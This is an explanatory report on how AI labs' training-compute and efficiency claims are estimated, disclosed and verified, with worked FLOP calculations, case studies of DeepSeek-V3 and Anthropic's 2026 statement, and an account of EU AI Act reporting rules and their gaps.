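# Third-party verification of AI labs' training compute and efficiency claims

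## What does a lab claim when it reports training compute or effective compute?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is the nearest thing the field has to a common measure of size. Larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, and a developer can estimate a run's size before starting it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues for these reasons that regulators should use training compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. The EU's AI Act attaches extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and American rules have used a threshold of 10^26.

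Legal duties are only one reason to want the number checked. Some people took Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to have promised in its early years that its releases would not push the frontier forward, and a promise like that means little without some measure of where the frontier is. More recently, people inside and outside the labs have proposed ways to pace AI development, which Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, defines as intervening to delay the arrival of AIs at a given level of capability. Lifland argues that nearly every such proposal, short of switching the chips off, needs verified reports of how companies use their computers. (Some proposals would put the limit on a model's skill at predicting text instead.)

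A reported compute figure can leave unclear which training stages and which models it covers. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders had generally guessed too high, according to the Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Another user replied that "most" still allows the company's largest models to exceed 10^26 operations.

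### The work behind the number

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives solving science problems and writing code as examples of what this stage teaches.

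Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. This is a quantity of computation, whereas chip makers advertise a speed, FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because their abbreviations look almost alike. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, which has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At that speed, it would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

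### Counting from the model, and counting from the chips

Someone who knows the design of the model can count like this:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The industry counts these as two operations, a convention that *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) sets out. The backward pass works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It takes about twice as many operations because, for every parameter, the computer must find how the error depends on that parameter and also carry the error signal back to the previous layer.

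Counting just the active parameters matters a great deal for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Beam, a model from the AI company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters but uses 23.4 billion for each token (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 21.

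The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in the attention layers, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. The omission is small for ordinary text lengths. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared two estimates for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

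Someone who knows the machines and not the model can count from the other end:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. The peak speed also depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles it, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two from that mistake alone.

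For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the first formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A lab with 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. It would finish the training run in 2.25 million seconds, or about 26 days.

An observer who knew the chips and the 26 days but had to guess the utilisation would have a much less certain estimate. It would be 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 1.35 × 10^25 at 60%, with the EU's threshold of 10^25 between the two.

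Beam allows the same exercise on a real run. Its 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 chips over 21.9 days, and counts each chip's peak as 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilisation averaged 18% over the steps the chips executed, and only 77% of the calendar time went into steps that survived into the final model, because crashes, restarts and other uses of the cluster took up the rest. Multiplying these figures gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, within 10% of the count from parameters and tokens. The report's introduction highlights two more favourable figures, 21% utilisation in steady running and 92.3% productive time near the end of the run. Using those instead gives 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% more than the count from parameters and tokens.

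The close agreement is also a weaker check than it appears. Reflection calculates utilisation by multiplying six operations per active parameter per token by the tokens processed each second, then dividing by the peak speed. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing systems, likewise uses the model's design when it calculates utilisation from recordings of GPU activity. The second formula therefore already contains most of the first. If a lab misreported its active parameters, the error would affect both counts and they would still agree. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the two counts as a final validation step, which seems right, but the comparison is an independent check only if the utilisation figure is measured on the chips themselves or comes from somebody other than the lab.

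### Operations the model needs and operations the chips perform

Even with a perfect record of what its chips did, a lab has to choose which operations to count. It can count model operations, which are those the training algorithm requires, or hardware operations, which are all those the chips execute, including repeated work.

The usual cause of repeated work is a shortage of memory. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and storing all of them for a large model takes more memory than the chips have. Engineers therefore discard many of them and calculate them again when needed. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) explains that full recomputation means executing the forward pass a second time. This adds two operations per parameter per token, raising the total from 6 to 8. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation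 in Large Transformer Models*, Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022) found that full recomputation added 30–40% to the running time of NVIDIA's own training jobs. They developed methods that avoid most of it, which raised utilisation, counted in model operations, from 42.1% to 54.2% on a model with 530 billion parameters.

In the worked example, full recomputation would turn 9 × 10^24 model operations into 1.2 × 10^25 hardware operations. The two counts fall on either side of 10^25, even though the model's parameters and training data are the same. The use of recomputation can also vary within a single project. Reflection needed none for Beam's pretraining but used full recomputation for reinforcement learning on long texts. If a lab publishes a total without saying which kind of operation it counted, readers are left with an uncertainty of up to a third.

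### Effective compute

A count of raw operations doesn't measure how well a lab used them. Researchers keep finding better model designs, data and training methods, and a newer recipe may need only one chip to reach a result that took an older one several. The efficiency multiplier is how many times more compute the older recipe, called the baseline, would need to reach the same result. (*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the name "algorithmic multiplier".) Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier. If the recipe of the lab in the example is 5 times as efficient as its baseline, its run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP amounts to 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP of effective compute relative to that baseline.

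Reflection's report shows how a lab gets such a number. The team trains a series of small and medium models with the old recipe and records the loss of each, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It fits a curve through the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, L is the loss, c is the level that the loss approaches but never reaches, and b is negative, so more compute means lower loss. The team then trains a model with one change to the recipe, uses the curve to find how much compute the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss, and divides that by the compute the new model used. For example, if the new model used 10^22 FLOP and the old recipe would have needed 3 × 10^22, the multiplier is 3. Reflection treats changes of less than 5% as noise.

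The old recipe's compute in that division comes from a fitted curve, often at a size where nobody has trained the old recipe. The gain can also change with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, where mixture-of-experts designs cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A lab that reports a multiplier therefore needs to state the baseline, measure of success and scale it used. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure.

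### Quantity, completeness and efficiency

A lab's statement about compute can contain up to three different claims, and they call for different evidence.

A lab makes a claim of quantity when it says that a training run used X operations. It can support this claim with records of the model's design and the number of training tokens, or with records of the chips it used and their logs.

Completeness is the claim that no other computation went into the model. Even honest records of one run cannot establish this, because the missing work would have been done elsewhere, possibly on another company's machines. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the example of the small model phi-4. A stronger model, GPT-4o, generated training text for it, using the equivalent of about 25% of phi-4's pretraining budget. A lab may also train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher".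 DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A report of the student's run alone would be accurate but would omit most of the compute that went into the model.

Sources disagree about which compute belongs in the total. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. That argument is weaker now. Beam's reinforcement learning occupied about 10,500 chips for four weeks, a little over twice the chip-days of its pretraining, although chip-days are not FLOP and roughly four in five of those chips were producing attempts at tasks, not updating the model. Erben and colleagues would include every computation that directly changes the final model's parameters. They would leave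 out abandoned experiments and, by their own principle, reusable synthetic data. The EU AI Act's wider notion of cumulative training compute includes synthetic data.

When a lab claims that its methods are M times more efficient than a baseline, it is comparing its own training run with the run the older method would have needed to reach the same result. That second run usually did not happen, so logs cannot settle the claim. Somebody has to run the older method, at least at small scale, and the parties have to agree on what counts as the same result.

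An error in one claim can also distort another. The reported compute is the denominator of the multiplier, so a lab that leaves half of the operations out of its count doubles its apparent efficiency. McCandlish's statement contains some of each claim. It sets an upper limit on quantity, and the clarification about later training stages partly addresses completeness. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, but he acknowledged that it cannot see their training figures, so this efficiency claim has no measured baseline.

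### Estimates, disclosures, audits and certificates

Who reports a compute figure, and what they have seen, matters as much as the figure itself. An estimate comes from someone outside the lab who reasons from public clues, while a disclosure, such as McCandlish's figures, comes from the lab itself. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing his figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage, which may be some reason to take them seriously, but readers still have only the company's word for them.

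In an audit, an outside party examines the lab's records and reports on them. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a detailed audit scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log every job on its chips and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would verify the summary, estimate the error rate, and list any discrepancies it could not resolve. Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published figures on how it divides its compute and announced plans to embed outside evaluators with access to its systems and data.

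Even when a verifier has deep access to a lab, outsiders may not be able to follow the verifier's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which is a different question from training compute but a useful precedent. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

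A certificate is narrower than an audit report and commits its author to more. The certifier vouches for one exact claim, under a stated definition and within a stated margin of error, so that a regulator or a rival lab can act on it without seeing the evidence. The margin is needed because both ways of counting give approximations, and Erben and colleagues suggest that rules should allow for one. In the worked example, a certifier confident in the figure of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to within 10% could declare the run below 10^25, but would have to decline if the margin were 15%, because the true figure could then be above the threshold.

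## How well can outsiders estimate a lab's training compute?

Most compute figures in circulation are uncertified estimates by outsiders, many from Epoch AI's public database of models. The margin of error an estimate needs depends on what the lab has published or accidentally revealed.

### Four kinds of clue

Training compute is easiest to estimate when a lab publishes its model's active parameters and training tokens. An outsider can then count operations from the model's design. In *Estimation*, its database guide, Epoch AI prefers this method to working from hardware. The method requires no guess at utilisation, and the formula's own error is small, so nearly all the remaining error lies in the published inputs. Epoch AI labels such estimates "high-precision" in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP. They include ByteDance's Doubao-pro at 2.5 × 10^25 and Inflection-2, from the start-up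 Inflection, at 1.0 × 10^25. The Inflection-2 estimate is exactly at the EU's threshold, so even high precision is of little use to a regulator.

Labs that keep a model's design secret sometimes reveal or leak how many chips they used and for how long. Epoch AI used GPT-4's hardware and training time to estimate its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and labels the estimate low-precision. Even if an outsider knows the exact number of chips and days, their highest estimate can be six times their lowest if they have to guess both the utilisation and the number format.

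Training cost is a less precise guide to compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If the true figure was $50 million and the chips were NVIDIA H100s, which peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, then a price of $4 per chip-hour and 30% utilisation would give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A price of $2 per chip-hour and 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic would give 9 × 10^25. The second estimate is nearly seven times the first, even though both assume the same exact budget, which outsiders didn't know.

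When a lab publishes nothing about a model's size, chips or cost, outsiders have to estimate its training compute from how well it performs. In the simplest version, an analyst fits a curve relating benchmark scores to compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, it combined scores with hardware details to get 5 × 10^25 FLOP, another low-precision figure.

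Inferring compute from scores assumes that the secretive lab trains about as efficiently as the labs on the curve, which is a poor assumption for a leading lab. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) reports that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute. The comparison left out many of the best models because nobody had compute estimates for them. If a lab's methods are better than those behind the curve, the analyst will attribute the difference to compute and overestimate how much the lab used.

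Reinforcement learning adds to this error. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and OpenAI's o1-high scored 77%. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training behind that jump probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though it is not certain that o1 started from GPT-4o. An analyst who had only the scores would have inferred a far larger training run.

Even with better measurements of capability, outsiders can't estimate training compute from it without guessing the lab's efficiency, which the lab keeps secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to place models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, but its method deliberately makes no assumption about how compute relates to performance. A model's position on that scale therefore doesn't by itself show how many operations its training took.

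Epoch AI is open about the uncertainty in its estimates. Since June 2024, according to its *Changelog*, it has defined the database's confidence ratings by 90% confidence intervals, so a rating shows how far the true value could plausibly be from the estimate. It lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP with the label "speculative". The number can mislead readers when someone copies it into a chart or policy paper without the label.

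People can also cite an estimate without saying how it defines training compute. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training compute, but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, so an estimate can be accurate by its definition and still be lower than the EU's cumulative count.

### DeepSeek-V3, counted from both ends

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its model DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to check the training compute in two ways, from the model's size and training data and from the chip time used. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion training tokens and 2.664 million GPU-hours of pretraining on NVIDIA H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed for the arithmetic used in training.

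The model's design gives:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The 2.664 million chip-hours equal 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore imply 35% utilisation, which is well within the usual range of 20% to 60%.

However, DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the chips' 8-bit peak is twice as high. Utilisation measured against that peak was only 17%. Because the run mixed formats, the fair figure lies somewhere between 17% and the figure for the lower peak. Even 17% would not be strange, since Reflection reported an average of 18% for Beam. On these numbers, the GPU-hours are believable.

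Someone who knew only the GPU-hours would have found the training compute harder to estimate. Assuming 16-bit arithmetic and the usual range of utilisation, they would have estimated between 1.9 × 10^24 and 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which includes the correct figure. If they had assumed 8-bit arithmetic instead, their range would have been 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which excludes the correct figure and extends above the EU's threshold.

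The same arithmetic would have exposed an impossible claim. Even if every chip ran continuously at its 8-bit peak, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 460,000 H800-hours. If a lab had claimed to have pretrained this model in 300,000 hours, outsiders could have determined without access to its records that something in the claim was wrong.

A plausible utilisation figure doesn't rule out misreporting, because utilisation is a ratio. If DeepSeek had halved both its token count and its GPU-hours in the report, the implied utilisation would still be 35%. Outsiders can check the parameter count, and how many parameters each token uses, because DeepSeek released the model. But they can't reliably tell from the model how many tokens it was trained on.

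The two other inputs are also less independent than they look. The report says pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that rate by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2.664 million GPU-hours. The total therefore appears to have been calculated from a rounded rate rather than read from a log. This doesn't suggest wrongdoing, but any error in the rate or the token count would have carried over into the total.

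The figures also don't show what else DeepSeek was running. Pretraining would have taken about 54 days on the 2,048 chips the report describes, whether the company owned only those chips or 50,000. The report explicitly excludes earlier research and trial runs. It lists just 5,000 GPU-hours for post-training, or about two and a half hours on that cluster, but this stage used outputs from another DeepSeek model in the R1 series, a family trained to reason at length. The table doesn't include the compute used to train that model.

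### The $5.6 million figure

The most famous number in DeepSeek's report is its estimated training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the full 2.788 million GPU-hours, including the later stages of training, by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The calculation can be correct even if nobody paid that amount. At $4 per GPU-hour, the same run would have cost $11.2 million, with the same FLOP count.

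Commentators soon compared this price with figures for other labs that may have covered quite different things. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares DeepSeek's $5–6 million with approximately $100 million for GPT-4o. It also attributes the cost to a version of the model released in March 2025, three months after the report that gave the numbers, so the cost excludes any further training for the new version.

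Critics mostly disputed the comparison rather than the figures for the run itself. In the essay on DeepSeek where he remarked on the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, and that its total spending as a company was not vastly different from theirs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Both objections could be right and the figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours still be correct, because that figure covers a single training run and the objections concern the whole company's spending.

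In September 2025, DeepSeek reported in a *Nature* paper that making R1 from V3's base model cost an additional $294,000, again at $2 per GPU-hour. That is 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5.5% of V3's pretraining. Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an earlier stage of the same project, used a fifth of the pretraining compute, or about 530,000 GPU-hours at V3's pretraining speed. If DeepSeek's figure is accurate, Epoch AI's estimate was more than three times the true amount.

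### Anthropic's correction

Anthropic similarly surprised the estimators on 4 December 2026, when its chief architect, McCandlish, posted on X that most of its releases that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. McCandlish added that many had taken considerably less, and that some of the models below that limit had pushed the frontier of capabilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same ceiling in the article in which he released the company's pretraining loss curve, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reported.

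Kaplan's explanation was that better algorithms had come to drive most of the growth in capabilities. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account in the Chinese technology press, he also thought that a developer that set no limits on its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning consume so much of it.

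One outside estimate, Epoch AI's speculative 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude Sonnet 4, was already below the new ceiling, but the statement doesn't cover Sonnet 4, which came out in 2025. A better example of the error comes from Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who publishes detailed estimates of training runs and replied in backslashN's thread. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 series with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

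Nesov's revision shows how much room there was in the guess. The earlier estimate had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them. The new one has about 450 billion and 60. Put through the usual formula, these give:

6 × 6.5 × 10^11 × 7.8 × 10^13 = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

6 × 4.5 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^13 = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The first change roughly halves the total, since a smaller model at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is also trained on fewer tokens, and the second halves it again. Nesov also lowered the assumed utilisation, from 60–70% to about 40%, to keep the model's running costs in line with Anthropic's profit margins. So two descriptions of the same model, one with four times the compute of the other, could both fit roughly the same commercial evidence, and Nesov chose between them only after Anthropic commented.

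McCandlish's statement gives no figure for any particular model, and "most" refers to the number of models, so a small release such as Haiku 5.5 counts as much as a large one such as Fable 5.2. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models could well have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too, while Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably took less. That would be consistent with the statement, because some of the smaller models could have advanced the frontier when they appeared.

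The statement also covers only models that Anthropic has released, so it doesn't show how much compute the company's strongest model took. 机器之心 lists three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that appear in Kaplan's charts, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's own capabilities index.

McCandlish's clarification about post-training resolves the most obvious uncertainty, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute used to generate synthetic data or train a teacher model. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic could truthfully report less than 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4.8 even if training Mythos 5 took more. Nesov also points out that outsiders don't know which number format the FLOP refer to, which makes any comparison with chip-based estimates less certain.

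The correction is therefore weaker evidence than DeepSeek's report, even though it comes from people who know the answer. DeepSeek published tokens, parameters and hours that outsiders could test against one another, while Anthropic published only an upper limit. Anthropic also has a stake in the argument, because a low compute figure for powerful models helps its case for a lower legal threshold, which 机器之心 notes it had been requesting since June. The competitive harm that McCandlish mentioned counts in the statement's favor. The statement is probably true, since analysts who underrate a leading lab's efficiency would be expected to overestimate its compute, though outsiders have corrected their estimates on the word of the lab they were trying to check.

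Commenters quickly turned to what the figure would mean for international agreements. backslashN called it really bad news for proposals that depend on monitoring large clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user in the thread concluded that covert projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

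Nesov was less alarmed and thought the answer depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a secret project using those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Both of Nesov's inputs are the same kind of guess as the one that had just proved wrong, which is a fair reason not to rely on either conclusion.

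### What an error of a factor of four does to a threshold

Suppose an outside estimate could be off by a factor of four in either direction, about the size of Nesov's revision. It would then have to be below 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to show with confidence that a model is under a threshold of 10^26, and above 4 × 10^26 to show that it is over. Estimates between those values are inconclusive, including Epoch AI's for Sonnet 4 and both of Nesov's for the Opus 4 series. For a threshold of 10^25, the inconclusive range is 2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25, which includes GPT-4.

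Errors of this size matter much less for other purposes. An outsider can tell a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26 using rough information about chips and dates, and can rule out a claim that would need chips to run faster than their peak speed. A regulator could reasonably use such estimates to decide which labs to question first.

Collections of estimates need more care, because errors in the same direction do not average out. Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. Its uncertainty range allows for changes in chip prices, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute among their models. If outsiders also tend to overestimate the training compute of the most efficient labs, as Kaplan and McCandlish say they have, a projection based on those estimates will wrongly count some models as above that threshold.

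## What must labs report by law, and does anyone check the numbers?

Outside estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is above a legal compute threshold, so regulators depend on figures from the labs. In the European Union, a lab has to send the regulator its own estimate when a model crosses the threshold. California and New York also use compute to decide which models their laws cover, but a lab can obey those laws without reporting its compute.

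### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Article 51 limits this class to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities can't be tested before a model exists, the Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

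A provider may contest that presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite its training compute. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safety measures doesn't help, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

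Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it expects labs to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts, because they plan large runs and reserve chips well in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks begin then. If it is lower, the lab has to keep adding compute from fine-tuning and later updates to the total, because the Commission treats whatever a company builds on one large pretraining run as a single model.

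The notice should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the lab arrived at it, including any approximations. It doesn't have to include logs or chip records. Erben and colleagues wanted labs to send more information, including the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, the length of the run and the model's basic design. They also wanted every lab to report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model, but the Commission lets labs choose either method.

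### What goes into the European count

The annex to the guidelines uses the two formulas already described, under the names "hardware-based" and "architecture-based". It also settles several points that are ambiguous in other published figures. All operations count equally, whatever their number format. Recomputation doesn't count, so the European figure counts model operations.

A lab using the hardware method could overcount its training compute. The annex defines utilisation only as the average percentage of GPU utilisation, and a measurement from the chips would include the repeated work. In the worked example with 100 billion active parameters, full recomputation raised the count from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a lab that forgot to subtract the repeated work would notify the Commission of a model below the threshold.

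As a general rule, a lab should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, even for samples the lab throws away. If it generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute used to produce all 100.

Discarded samples can make the difference at the threshold. Suppose that 1 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens in the worked example came from another model with 100 billion active parameters, and that the lab kept one sample in ten. The other model then generated 10 trillion tokens. Generating text takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token:

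2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding this to the 9 × 10^24 FLOP of training gives 1.1 × 10^25, so the lab has to notify. If the lab counted only the samples it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24 and it wouldn't have to.

The list of exclusions is longer. Labs may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because these measure the model without improving it
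- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- the training of a teacher model from which the new model learned
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts during reinforcement learning
- research that improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it.

Some of these exclusions create odd incentives. A lab could lower its compute count by publishing its synthetic data. It could also train a very large teacher model, keep it in-house and release only the student models. The Commission would count the compute used to generate private training text for the students, but not the compute used to train the teacher. If Opus 4.8 was trained with Mythos 5 as its teacher, as Nesov speculates, its European figure would leave out the training of Mythos 5.

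The exclusion of research matters most for efficiency claims. The guidelines' example of excluded research is exploratory work that leads to more efficient training techniques, which is where efficiency multipliers come from. Suppose a lab could train a model with its old recipe for 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Instead, it spends 4 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments, finds a recipe three times as efficient, and trains an equally capable model for 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The lab has used almost twice as much compute in total as the old recipe required, but its reportable figure is two-thirds lower and falls below the threshold.

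The exclusion can reasonably be defended, because one experiment can improve a dozen later models and there's no obvious way to divide its compute among them. Erben and colleagues compare discarded experiments to the insights every lab takes from earlier work. But the exclusion means the European figure gives no information about efficiency. A lab doesn't have to report a multiplier, a baseline or the size of its research program, so the Commission can't tell from a notice whether a small number reflects a modest model or a very efficient training method.

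### A margin of 30%

The Commission accepts any method if, in the lab's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A notice of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore covers true values from about 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. The lab must document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

The 30% margin is sensible for an estimate that a lab makes before training, but it makes the threshold less precise. The true figure is certain to be below 10^25 FLOP only if the estimate is below 7.7 × 10^24, and certain to be above it only if the estimate exceeds 1.43 × 10^25. Between these values, two honest labs with identical models could reach different conclusions about whether to notify. That range is still far narrower than the inconclusive range for outside estimates.

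### What the Commission can check

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's most useful power for checking compute is the power to demand information. As Erben and colleagues explain, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that covers the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The Commission can ask for this documentation, and for the inputs behind an estimate, then repeat the calculation. Article 78 protects any trade secrets it receives. Under Article 101, it can fine a lab that replies with false or misleading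 information or fails to notify. Evaluating the model is less helpful because test scores are a poor guide to training compute.

None of this amounts to a routine audit, and the Commission has not publicly reported checking any lab's compute figure. It describes its enforcement as collaborative and staged, with informal contact during training. It also has few people for the job. According to the Commission's website, the AI Office, which carries out this part of the Act, had more than 125 staff in 2025, and only one of its five units handled AI safety.

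Some models also fall outside the Commission's practical reach. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. The Act is also hard to apply to models that a lab uses only internally, because it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market. The three unreleased Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts show how capable such models can be.

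The threshold appears to be unchanged. The Act allows the Commission to adjust it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when algorithms or hardware improve, but the Commission does not seem to have done so. The amendments the EU agreed in 2026 were mainly about delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems.

### Runs that a lab underreports, and runs it never reports

The study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, has a chapter on verification. It covers two ways a lab could evade the rules. The lab could declare a model but understate its compute, or it could avoid declaring the model at all.

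The easiest check proposed for declared models is to compare the compute estimated from the hardware with the compute estimated from the model's design. Under this proposal, a gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two. A lab with a model at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have to under-report its compute by less than half to get below the 10^25 threshold, so the most important kind of false report can be no larger than the ordinary difference between the methods.

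A regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy used in training. A dishonest lab would then have to keep its false figures consistent across all three estimates, but all three still come from the lab. Erben and colleagues accept that such comparisons can't detect a careful fraud. They think detecting one would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have direct access to the hardware. Records from cloud companies would be somewhat independent, though many of their data centres are outside the EU's jurisdiction.

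Undeclared runs leave no figure to check, so the study proposes mapping large computing clusters using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy data. Meta, for example, announced a plan to acquire 350,000 H100s. Few companies own clusters large enough for these runs, so the map would be manageable. However, it would show only who could train a large model, because the same chips can also be used to answer users' questions. Rules requiring cloud companies to identify large customers would help find those who rent clusters.

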